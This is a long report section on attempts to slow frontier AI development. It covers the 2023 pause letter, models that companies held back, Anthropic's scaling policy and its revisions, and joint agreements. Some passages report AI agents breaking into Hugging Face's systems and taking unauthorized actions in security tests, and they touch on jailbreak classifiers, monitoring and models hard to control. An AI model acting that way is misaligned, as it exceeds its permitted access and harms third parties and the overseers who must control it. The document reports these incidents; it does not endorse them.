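Critics mostly objected that the pause was impractical. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called it a collective action problem, meaning that no company wants to stop unless the others do. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, said it was "not plausibly implementable". Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to warn about AI, objected that the research would happen in China instead. The institute replied that six months was too short for other countries to catch up, and that the companies might privately welcome a pause if a joint public commitment eased the competitive pressure. In the toy game that Katja Grace had described a few months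 earlier, two players who both hold off have no reason to start. But each needs a way to know that the other is holding off, and the letter called for verification without offering a method. The problem existed even without a Chinese rival, because Google was already training Gemini.

Others thought the letter did harm. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, accused its organizers of "virtue signaling" and said they had lost credibility with the developers they needed to persuade, according to Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't*. Other critics thought the signatories were exaggerating what models could do at the time, and some people worry that such exaggeration attracts more money to AI.

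### Whether the letter changed opinion or policy

The organizers claim the letter had a large effect on public debate. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) lists what had happened since March: a tougher draft of the EU's AI law, hearings in Congress, emergency meetings at the White House, and polls in which Americans preferred a slowdown. Axios largely agreed that the letter had helped make deep fears about AI respectable.

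Some of this influence is easy to trace. Hawley brought up the letter in the Senate and asked each witness whether they supported a pause. The institute also says that UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, used the letter to press governments to adopt its principles on AI ethics faster.

The larger claims are much harder to support, because other events could explain the same effects. ChatGPT had come out in November 2022 and GPT-4 two weeks before the letter, and either could have prompted hearings and White House meetings without it. Marcus told the senators that he had turned from technical writing to policy in February, after watching Microsoft's chatbot Sydney misbehave. OpenAI had also raised the idea of slowing down before March. The letter quotes its earlier statement that developers might at some point need to agree to limit the growth of training compute.

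The polls have a different weakness. In September Tegmark cited one in which two-thirds of Americans wanted some kind of pause, which shows that the idea was popular but not that the letter made it so. To measure the letter's effect, a pollster would need to have asked the same question shortly before and after 29 March, and even then it would be hard to separate that effect from the effect of GPT-4's release that month.

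Senators at the May hearing shared the letter's concern but rejected a pause. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, warned that "the world won't wait". Cory Booker said, "Nobody's pausing. This thing is a race." The senators were more receptive to Altman's proposal for an agency to license the most capable models. By September Marcus was complaining that there had been plenty of talk but no new laws. The institute's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, told Axios that the companies' voluntary commitments to the White House were "not nearly up to the task". He now placed his hopes in a British summit that November.

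The mood in Washington also changed. When Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, the hearing was about beating China, and he stressed that American AI must not be "slowed down" by badly designed rules, as Fortune (2025) reported. Even if the letter made it easier to argue for slowing down in 2023, it didn't stop Altman from arguing the opposite two years later.

In October 2025 the institute followed the letter with a short statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental work. The prohibition would last until there is broad scientific agreement that developers can build such systems safely and strong public support for doing so. The statement named no model and set no number of months, so it avoided Altman's objection to a pause of fixed length. Hinton, who had thought the 2023 pause made no sense, signed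 it.

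## Models that companies finished and held back

Some companies have finished a model and then kept it from the public for a while, which is easier than stopping training, as the 2023 letter asked. OpenAI held back GPT-4 for about seven months, and Anthropic held back the first Claude for at least nine. These delays may have put off the commercial rush into AI by a few months in 2022. But the developers meanwhile kept using the models and mostly kept working on new ones, so the delays are weak evidence that frontier development slowed.

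### GPT-4, August 2022 to March 2023

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, which describes the model's risks, gives "acceleration risk" as one reason for the wait. The company worried that a launch could set off a race, with lower safety standards and faster AI development.

The first version of the text, in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), gives the length of the safety work as eight months. The current version gives six, with a footnote explaining that some of the work, such as testing earlier snapshots of the model, began before that. Both versions date the end of training to August and the start of launch preparations to early August, a little over seven months before release. The eight months must therefore include some work from before training ended.

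It is much harder to say how much of the seven months was extra caution. "Finished training" probably refers to the main run, because OpenAI tuned the model heavily afterwards. More than 50 outside experts tried to make early versions misbehave, and OpenAI used what they found to retrain the model. It also trained GPT-4 to make fewer things up, partly with answers that ChatGPT users had flagged as false, which it could not have had before ChatGPT came out in November. This work raised the model's accuracy on one test of truthfulness from about 30 percent to about 60 percent. A model that gets more facts right is both safer and a better product, so OpenAI would have wanted much of this work done anyway.

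OpenAI also used GPT-4 before releasing it, to grade answers in the model's own safety training and to help build filters for harmful content. Meanwhile, the public was discovering ChatGPT, which ran on the older GPT-3.5, and most people didn't know that OpenAI already had a better model.

OpenAI recruited people with strong records in forecasting competitions to predict how concrete signs of acceleration would be affected by changes to the GPT-4 launch, including its timing, its publicity and the way OpenAI sold access. The forecasters expected less acceleration if OpenAI waited a further six months, and also if it launched GPT-4 more quietly than GPT-3.

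OpenAI didn't explain why it decided against the further six months. It wrote that recent launches had shown the limits of keeping publicity low when people can easily try a new ability themselves. It published none of the forecasters' numbers, so the slowdown they expected from the wait could have been two weeks or several months. OpenAI called the method experimental.

OpenAI could probably have waited without giving up its lead. GPT-4 topped Epoch's index for a year, while no later model has led for much more than three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). If GPT-4 had come out in September 2023 and rivals had kept to the same dates, it would still have led for about six months. The forecasters' advice made sense only if rivals would have moved more slowly without GPT-4 to react to, and in that case its lead would have lasted longer.

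### The first Claude

Anthropic wrote in *Core views on AI safety*, published on 8 March 2023, that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of offering it to the public. It explained that it didn't want to speed up progress in AI capabilities and that it tried to be thoughtful about demonstrating them. It began offering Claude to customers once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed, and opened access more widely on 14 March 2023, the day OpenAI released GPT-4.

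Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude in 2022 is perhaps the best candidate for a release delay that slowed the whole field. If Anthropic had launched Claude that July and caused the same excitement as ChatGPT did at the end of November, the rush of money and competitors would have started more than four months earlier. But Anthropic was a small company that few people had heard of, and the July version might not have impressed anybody. Even if it had, losing four months of investment wouldn't necessarily have delayed the best models by four months, because some of the money would have gone to products or to companies far behind the leaders.

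OpenAI's release of ChatGPT ended any benefit from Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude. Anthropic's reason for waiting depended on Claude being well ahead of what the public could use, so it no longer applied once another company released something similar. This kind of restraint lasts only until one capable company decides to release its model.

People in the field later disagreed about whether Anthropic had led them to believe it would release only second-best models. The 2023 statement contains no such promise, and a year later Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which beat GPT-4's record.

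### OpenAI's open-weight model

OpenAI's postponements in 2025 were shorter and concerned an *open-weight* model, one whose weights anyone can download. Altman had planned to release it in early summer. In June he delayed it until later in the summer because his researchers had done something unexpected that he thought was worth the wait. On 11 July, with the launch due the following week, he postponed it again for more safety tests, pointing out that OpenAI could not take the weights back once they were released. OpenAI released the model, gpt-oss, on 5 August.

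Safety therefore accounts for about three weeks of the delay. OpenAI also studied the worst case by retraining the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that even this version fell short of its threshold for high risk. The postponement can't have slowed the frontier, because OpenAI rated the larger gpt-oss model about equal to o4-mini, which it had been selling since April. It might have delayed developers who build on open models by three weeks, but they had other open models to work with.

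### Claude Mythos Preview

By 2026 companies were holding back models for more specific reasons. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February, and the company announced the model in April. Anthropic wrote in the system card that it had decided not to make the model generally available because of the large increase in capabilities. It was worried about hacking, because the model could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system. In a program called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to a limited set of partners, who used the model to find and fix flaws in their own software. Anthropic's scaling policy did not require the restriction. Cost may also have been a reason, because Anthropic described the model as very expensive to run and wanted to make it more efficient before any general release.

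In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger thezvi called the model of that name the first since GPT-2 in 2019 that a company had initially withheld from the public entirely. The developers of GPT-4 and the first Claude had also withheld them for months, but had not announced them during that time.

The full restriction didn't last long. In late May, Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026) reported that Anthropic credited "swift progress" on safeguards for the planned release. DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* explains that Anthropic then launched two versions of one model. Vetted partners got Claude Mythos 5, while everyone else got Claude Fable 5, which doesn't respond to prompts on security, biology or chemistry. The public waited about two months from the announcement for most of the model's abilities, not counting an interruption that the US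 government ordered in June.

Those two months may have helped defenders. Epoch AI counted about 1,500 serious software flaws that 21 notable organizations disclosed in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. Some of these flaws would have been found anyway, and disclosing a flaw doesn't mean that every user has installed the fix. Still, this is the clearest sign in any of these cases that delaying a release achieved something. It didn't depend on slowing the frontier, because defenders needed a head start on attackers and restricted access gave them one. When Anthropic later added about 150 organizations, *Expanding Project Glasswing* estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people.

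### Astra, where the delay reached training

OpenAI went further in the summer of 2026. Its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of hacking ability. In response, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Separately, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in an upcoming model, Astra, and was pausing any internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, said that the company had held its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer and restarted it on 28 August. It promised a release soon, with the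 strongest hacking abilities reserved at first for a group of testers.

OpenAI's pause delayed development, so it could have delayed the frontier, depending on which company was ahead. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic had just concluded that its models needed no pause if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. One analyst quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) thought Anthropic was essentially in the lead. If so, OpenAI's pause probably didn't delay the frontier. If OpenAI was ahead, the pause could have delayed the frontier by a few weeks, but by no more than OpenAI's lead if Anthropic kept its pace. In Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute said that keeping humans in charge would take "more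 than a unilateral temporary pause".

The new monitoring could outlast the pause. OpenAI estimated that it adds roughly 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. With a fixed number of chips, that leaves about a sixth less computing for the monitored work. Research as a whole would slow by less than a sixth, since monitoring covers only some of the work, but unlike a two-week pause, the slowdown would last as long as the monitoring does.

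### Why the frontier can keep moving

Suppose a developer finishes a model in January, releases it in July, and still trains the next one on schedule. The release delay is six months and the frontier delay is zero. If the developer holds every later model for six months too, publicly available models will improve as fast as before, but each will arrive six months later.

A model that a company holds back may even speed up AI development. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal "Model 2" that was "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5" (quoted in thezvi 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). Anthropic had no plans to release it, but Axios reported that the company's staff used it heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, all of which can help build the next model. Anthropic may not have held Model 2 back out of caution, since it told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions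 that it never intends to release.

Keeping a model in-house also frees the chips that would have run it for customers. But the company loses the revenue from those customers, so its research could speed up or slow down.

When a company holds a model back, rivals can't study it or train their own models on its answers, a technique called *distillation*. Anthropic takes this threat seriously enough that Fable 5 doesn't respond to prompts about distillation either. Investors and executives elsewhere also see less reason to spend. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's most likely international effect was more demand for competing products in other countries, and holding a model back postpones that demand. Withholding a model therefore mostly causes follower delay. It slows the frontier only if the leading developers also learn from each other's releases or spend more because of them.

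Holding back a finished model should delay rivals more if the company also keeps it secret, but by 2026 companies had mostly stopped doing so. Anthropic publicly described what Mythos could do two months before the public could use a comparable model. Rivals could not copy the model's answers, but they knew that such a model was possible and had a reason to hurry. Within five months, OpenAI described its own model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected software.

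### The gap between internal and public models

When progress speeds up, the same wait leaves public models further behind internal ones. METR originally estimated that time horizons were doubling every seven months. At that rate, a wait as long as GPT-4's would let the best internal models reach twice the time horizon of the public ones. At the 3.6-month doubling time that METR reported in November 2026, they would reach nearly four times the horizon.

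According to more than two dozen unnamed sources in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), both companies by then already had unreleased models that were far more powerful than their public ones and hard or impossible to control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed that the companies could release them safely. Public results support the claim about power, since an unreleased version of Claude produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that month. The claims about control depend more on the sources, who had direct knowledge, though some also thought that training should stop.

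Staff at both companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. That would make release delays permanent and leave outside researchers and governments judging AI by models well behind the best. Unreleased models can also still be dangerous. An unreleased OpenAI model played a key role in the Hugging Face break-in, and OpenAI didn't find out for a week, Fortune (2026) reported. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and added that the company had delayed the main training run of a recent model to improve security. Delaying training can slow the frontier because it happens before the company has a model to use in-house.

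## Promises to pause in company safety policies

From 2023 onwards, companies published commitments to pause training as well as release if a model passed a danger threshold before the matching safeguards were ready. Pausing training matters because a company that only holds back a finished model can still train the next one. Anthropic's commitment is the best documented, and nothing in the public accounts of it suggests that it ever stopped a training run. It did lead the company to build better safeguards against misuse. Anthropic withdrew most of the commitment in February 2026, then voluntarily paused some training later that year.

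### How a conditional pause works

The threshold that first made Anthropic act concerns chemical and biological weapons. As worded in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model crosses it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, such weapons that have serious potential for catastrophic damage.

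Before 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required the company to first check whether a new model needed full testing. If it did, Anthropic had to test it for dangerous abilities and decide whether it had crossed the threshold. The company then had to assess its safeguards against two standards, one for misuse by the model's users and one for theft of the model's weights. Anthropic could proceed if the safeguards were good enough, but otherwise had to restrict the model's release and any further scaling.

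The delay from such a promise depends on when the model and its safeguards are ready. If the model will be ready in May and the safeguards in March, the promise causes no delay. If the safeguards won't be ready until August, the delay is three months. A company can avoid the delay by finishing the safeguards sooner, which is what the designers of these policies wanted. But it can also avoid it by concluding that its model hasn't crossed the threshold, settling for weaker safeguards, or changing the promise.

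The tests also have to give enough warning. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for a safety buffer, so that tests would give warning while a dangerous model was still a sixfold scale-up away. A year later Anthropic acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish this buffer, and that its methods could not predict with confidence how far away a dangerous model was. It had also finished one round of tests three days late, which hardly matters, and it lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six. Without a reliable buffer, a company might not learn that it should have paused until it already has the dangerous model.

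### What the companies promised

METR developed the idea of scaling policies in 2023 with Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic and led the rewrite of its policy. The obvious worry about these policies was that careless companies would keep scaling while cautious ones paused. METR's original post therefore suggested an escape clause. A company could keep scaling if it thought the risk from other developers was unacceptably high and it had exhausted other ways to prevent that risk, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would have to tell its employees, board and the government that it was using the clause and that its scaling was "no longer safe".

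Anthropic's first policy had a narrower exception, which let the company loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The October 2024 version widened the exception so that Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) called the new version more flexible but kept the main commitment, which was not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

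OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Under it, OpenAI graded the risk each model posed with safeguards in place as low, medium, high or critical. It would release only models graded medium or below, and would continue developing only those graded high or below. In April 2025 OpenAI added that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and that it would say so publicly if it did. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, was looser from the start. If a model reached a warning level before the safeguards were ready, the company would either pause development or release, or take other steps such as more precise testing. In February 2025 it added that its adherence to the framework might depend on whether others adopted similar rules.

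OpenAI's later clause is the easiest of these exceptions to use, because a rival only has to release something. METR's clause requires a company to try everything else first. All three companies also joined the similar promises announced in Seoul in 2024. But each company had written its own policy and could rewrite it, so none needed an exception to avoid following it.

### The ASL-3 safeguards of May 2025

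Anthropic came closest to triggering its promise to pause in May 2025, as it prepared to release Claude Opus 4. Its policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and earlier models had needed only ASL-2. With Opus 4, Anthropic could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from chemical and biological weapons was low. It had not shown that the risk was high either, but it activated the stricter ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution and released the model with them on 22 May.

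The safeguards against misuse relied on classifiers, which are separate AI models that check what users type and what the main model writes, and block dangerous material. Classifiers have to withstand *jailbreaks*, the tricks people use to get around a model's restrictions. Karnofsky says that researchers prioritized this work largely because of the policy. He also describes a lot of unglamorous coordination: engineers had to fit the classifiers into products without making them slow or expensive, other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless questions got blocked, and partners who sold access to the models had to run the same checks. He thinks that without a publicly declared goal, only some teams would have cared about this, and the protection would have been weak.

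The theft standard is the part of the promise that might have caused a delay. One of Anthropic's main measures was to limit how fast data could leave the computers that hold the model's weights. If the weights took up a terabyte and the limit were 10 megabytes a second, copying them out would take almost 28 hours, which would give the security team time to notice. Such a limit does less to stop an expert employee with authorized access, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about whether the standard covered that person. Karnofsky considers stopping such an employee an unrealistic goal in the time the company had.

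On 14 May, eight days before the release, Anthropic adopted the easier reading by amending a footnote. The old text had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The amendment, which Anthropic called a minor revision, excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider whom a state had compromised.

The revision was probably partly a clarification and partly a lowering of the bar. Some employees had always read the standard the easier way, and Karnofsky thinks Anthropic probably met that version even without the data limits. But Anthropic revised the text just before the stricter reading could have forced it to choose between securing its weights against its own experts, holding back Opus 4, and admitting to breaking its policy.

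No public evidence shows that the safeguards delayed Opus 4. Reviewing the policy in February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had been able to implement ASL-3 unilaterally and "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company", which suggests that any delay was short. The launch could still have slipped by a few days or weeks while engineers finished the classifiers, though only the company's internal schedule could confirm this. Such a slip would mainly have delayed the model's release rather than its development.

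The same review is evidence that no larger pause happened before 2026. Anthropic listed the policy's successes, including the classifiers and the similar policies of other companies, but did not mention a halt to training, which a company defending its safety record would have had good reason to include. In July 2026 it still said that a situation in which one developer stopped for safety while others raced ahead with weak protections "has not yet arisen".

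### What version 3.0 removed

The policy had gone through several smaller changes before Anthropic rewrote it, as the dated list that Anthropic keeps shows.

| Version | Took effect | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version, with the promise to pause |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | New thresholds and less frequent testing |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programs; the AI research threshold became two |
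| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | More insiders excluded from the ASL-3 theft standard |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Complete rewrite, without the general promise to pause |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clearer AI research threshold; explicit statement that Anthropic remains free to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | More power for the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, over outside reviews |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons |

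Version 3.4 followed on 8 July 2026 and keeps the structure of version 3.0.

As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without sufficient safeguards. Version 3.0 split this commitment into what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do and what the whole industry should do to keep the risk low. Most of the safeguards for the most dangerous models are in the second group, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following those on its own.

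Anthropic replaced the promise with two kinds of document. Frontier Safety Roadmaps set public goals that the company grades itself on but doesn't treat as binding. In February 2026, for example, it set out to find jailbreaks of its weapons classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its public bounty program combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company built an automated system, compared it with bounties run from April to September, and declared the goal met on 6 October, almost three months early. Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. They describe the dangers of its models, including some that it uses only internally, and explain why the company thinks the benefits justify those dangers. An outside expert must review a report if it covers a model that can largely automate AI research and its public version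 leaves out important information.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. Its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. The US government had turned toward competitiveness and away from safety rules. A single company might be unable to build the safeguards required at the highest levels. To support the last point, Anthropic cited the research organization RAND, which had concluded that nobody could currently secure a model against the most capable state hackers and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community. Anthropic had left the higher levels mostly undefined, so it could have kept the promise in name by writing easy standards for them, but it said that doing so would have undermined the policy's purpose.

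The one firm promise to delay that remains is Anthropic's. The company has promised to delay development and release if it has, or is about to have, a model that can largely automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

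This promise is much smaller, but it keeps the part most likely to delay the frontier, since a company that pauses alone gains time mainly when it is ahead. The demand for clear evidence weakens the promise, because a company can't easily see what its competitors are building. Anthropic concedes that it often won't know enough to tell whether the condition applies.

### The grey zone

METR and Karnofsky originally pictured a single danger line. A company would cross it early enough to avoid imposing serious risk on the world, but late enough to have evidence that could persuade governments and rivals. Karnofsky now thinks this was a mistake, because a company stops being able to make a good case that its model is safe well before it can convince most people that the model is dangerous. He calls the space between these two points the "grey zone".

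Suppose the best available evidence puts the chance that a model would enable a major biological attack between one in 100,000 and one in 20. A cautious company can't call the model safe, but a rival that doesn't want to pause can cite the lower number, and nobody can prove that number wrong.

Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests for biological weapons risk, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low. The tests didn't show that the risk was high either, because passing a biology test falls far short of helping someone make a weapon. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are released before they finish. Karnofsky wrote that more than nine months after activating its ASL-3 safeguards, the company still lacked compelling evidence that the danger was real.

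This makes it hard to decide where a promised pause should begin. If a company stops at the first line, it may wait a long time for evidence that would get anyone else to stop. Karnofsky expects the company would look deluded and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and hire. If it waits for the second line, it may by then have imposed a serious risk for months or years. He can imagine cases where a company should stop alone to sound the alarm, but he has little confidence that anyone can define them in advance.

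Critics on the forum LessWrong objected that Karnofsky was treating the political climate as something nobody could control. One argued that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had helped make a pause seem unthinkable, and that the company should be telling the public loudly that a pause was both possible and desirable. In February 2026 Anthropic instead announced, fairly calmly, that it could not keep the risk low without government help, and in the same document it withdrew its promise to try. Karnofsky replied that the new policy sends a true message, that the world can't leave AI safety to companies, and a critic answered that he had put this "two-thirds of the way into this document".

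The grey zone is a good reason to doubt that a lone pause would persuade anyone, but a weaker reason to think it would gain no time. If the leading company stops, its rivals still need time to catch up, whether or not they agree with its reasons.

### Pressure on the people judging the risk

The policy's next levels would have required protection against state-backed attackers. In early 2026 Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching, within two years, the capabilities that would trigger those levels. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build the protection that fast without pausing development, "potentially for years", or slowing it almost as much to concentrate on security. Everyone involved therefore knew that announcing a model had crossed one of the capability thresholds would mean a pause or a similar slowdown. He says this put "an enormous amount of pressure" on the company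 to find that its models lacked the dangerous abilities or that its safeguards were on track, though he doesn't think it led Anthropic to make any unreasonable judgments.

Pressure on the staff was a convenient argument for Karnofsky, who was defending the change. But it is also awkward for a company to admit, and Anthropic's own announcements fit his account. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed another of the old thresholds, the ability to fully automate the work of a junior AI researcher. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required judgments "more subjective than we would like". To its credit, it also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, similar to what the policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold.

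A company has little reason to bias its judgment to avoid losing three weeks, but a very strong reason to do so to avoid losing two years. So companies could be trusted least to hold themselves to the promises that could have gained the most time. An outside judge could have helped, but Anthropic made the decision about each threshold internally.

Karnofsky instead concludes that companies should set goals they can reach. He thinks ASL-3 worked because the target was ambitious but achievable. Work toward the next level lacked the same urgency, and the choice seemed to be between long shots and gradual improvements. He compares this to a runner who finishes a 5-kilometer race faster when aiming for a personal record than for a world record. He hopes the Roadmaps will motivate people in the same way, even though the worst consequence of missing a goal is now embarrassment and a bad performance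 review. Those consequences may well be enough to get a classifier built, but they won't stop a training run.

### Whether anyone had promised a pause

Karnofsky says a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal. He wanted the policies to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to test practices that governments could later require, and to build agreement about the risks. He didn't rule out that such a policy might cause a few developers with a big lead to slow down somewhat, but that was not one of his main hopes.

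Lawrence Chan, who co-wrote METR's original post, remembers a more ambitious goal. In *Have we already lost?*, he describes the promises as a way to "buy time", though he now thinks this vision is unlikely to work. Both accounts could be right, because people who worked on the same idea could want different things from it. The escape clause supports Karnofsky's account, since its drafters plainly expected that a company might have to keep going if others did. But its careful instructions suggest that they also took the possibility of a pause seriously.

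Karnofsky's earlier writing also supports both sides. Critics cited his *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, which described companies delaying development if necessary so that safeguards could be ready in time. Karnofsky pointed out that it also discussed escape clauses and presented the policies mainly as a route to regulation. A reader could easily have finished it expecting companies to pause.

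The critics have a stronger case about what Anthropic let people believe. One wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company "to a mast", as Odysseus was bound so that he could not steer toward the Sirens. By his account, they did not say that it depended on what other companies did. Another critic said that people had relied on the promise when choosing their careers. Anthropic was competing for the small number of people who worried about AI risk, and a promise to stop would have appealed to them.

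Karnofsky agrees that it was easy to get the impression of a binding promise, and says Anthropic is responsible for that. He guesses that the claims that people relied on the promise are at least partly true, but he is surprised by how few specifics he has seen about who promised what. He had always expected a completely new kind of policy to change dramatically. When critics objected that a commitment means nothing if a company can revise it at any time, he replied that the rewrite had taken a year from when he started pushing for it in February 2025.

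The year of internal argument suggests that the policy was hard to change, but not that the promise worked. Critics had worried all along that Anthropic would change the policy if its leaders came to think that pausing was a bad idea, and this is more or less what happened. Karnofsky also has a large personal interest in the matter, since he works for Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Critics complained that few people in the discussion had mentioned how much money was at stake. His claims about his own intentions therefore deserve some caution, but his descriptions of the policy's failures are more credible because they reflect badly on him and on the company.

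He also explained why Anthropic didn't wait to use the escape clause until it had to. He thought that nobody would react, although many people expected public alarm, and that other companies would learn they could scrap a promise as soon as it became inconvenient. He may be right, but Anthropic taught them a similar lesson by withdrawing early.

The promises may also have diverted effort from telling lawmakers directly that AI was advancing too fast. One critic guessed that around 60 percent of the AI safety field's talent and funding had moved into dangerous-capability tests and the promises tied to them. Others thought this was exaggerated, and someone from METR replied that only two or three of its employees had come from full-time technical safety jobs. Even if the guess is right, it isn't clear that appealing to lawmakers would have gained more time. Karnofsky saw almost no political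 support for slowing AI immediately, and regulators did at least adopt a weaker version of the company policies by requiring developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks.

### The pauses of 2026

Karnofsky predicted in February 2026 that no frontier company would slow down significantly because of a policy like this. Within months, Anthropic stopped the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks after its models took unauthorized actions during security tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). OpenAI had already paused for two weeks after a similar incident. Both companies paused because of these incidents, not because a test score had crossed a published threshold.

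On 30 November Amodei announced a more deliberate delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Anthropic had postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. The passage announcing this, quoted in full in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), describes the delay as proactive and doesn't mention the scaling policy. Amodei still called stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable" but argued that companies had to slow down enough to get through the next stretch safely. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) treated the postponement as a delayed release, although it delayed development too. Anthropic had separately held back some releases and limited its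 own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring.

The old promise would probably have been hardest to keep in the same month. Anthropic's current threshold for automated AI research is met if the company observes or expects two years of AI progress, at the earlier rate, in a single year, plausibly because AI is doing the research. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in an ordinary year, the combined gain is ninefold, so a year at twice the rate brings an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic stated in its investor prospectus that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model did not meet the threshold.

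Version 2.2 had a similar threshold, and by Karnofsky's account, crossing it would have forced Anthropic to choose between a very long pause and using the escape clause. Under the new policy, crossing the threshold leads to outside review and, if Anthropic is clearly ahead, a delay until the company has shown that it has contained the risk. Anthropic is unlikely to consider itself that far ahead, since Amodei wrote that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

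It is unclear whether dropping the promise made Anthropic less likely to stop. The change removed an obligation to pause for years, which the company would probably have escaped anyway, and a few months later Anthropic chose to pause for weeks. A company may find it easier to admit that a model needs more work when doing so doesn't commit it to an open-ended halt. But the incidents of that summer and growing public alarm also gave Anthropic reasons to slow down, and they might have had the same effect under the old policy.

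The announcement also counts against the idea that any company that paused alone would be badly damaged. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7 percent when the market opened. One morning of trading is weak evidence, and investors might have reacted very differently to a two-year pause.

A company's voluntary pauses are harder to plan around and harder to check than a rule. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, who welcomed the summer pauses but asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down". The conditional promises had offered that predictability. When Amodei announced the six-week delay, one LessWrong commenter wondered whether Anthropic had just finished a round of training and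 would have spent those weeks refining the resulting models anyway. Outsiders would need to see the company's earlier training schedule to find out.

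## Agreements among companies and government rules

Rivals can overtake a company that pauses alone, so advocates of delay also wanted joint promises and laws that would cover everyone. The table shows whether each of nine of these had a term about pace. Only two, OpenAI's charter and the Seoul commitments, took effect and contained a promise that could have stopped a company from developing a model, and no company has publicly invoked either. There is no good evidence that any of the nine delayed a frontier model.

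| Agreement or rule | Term about pace | Used by the end of 2025? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | Stop competing with a careful rival that is close to success | No |
| White House commitments, July 2023 | None | – |
| Frontier Model Forum, July 2023 | None | – |
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | None, only reporting | – |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Don't develop or deploy a model whose risks stay above set thresholds | Not publicly |
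| EU AI Act, in force August 2024 | Regulators can pull a model from the European market | No, enforcement began later |
| California's SB 1047, September 2024 | No release of a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No, vetoed |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | None | – |
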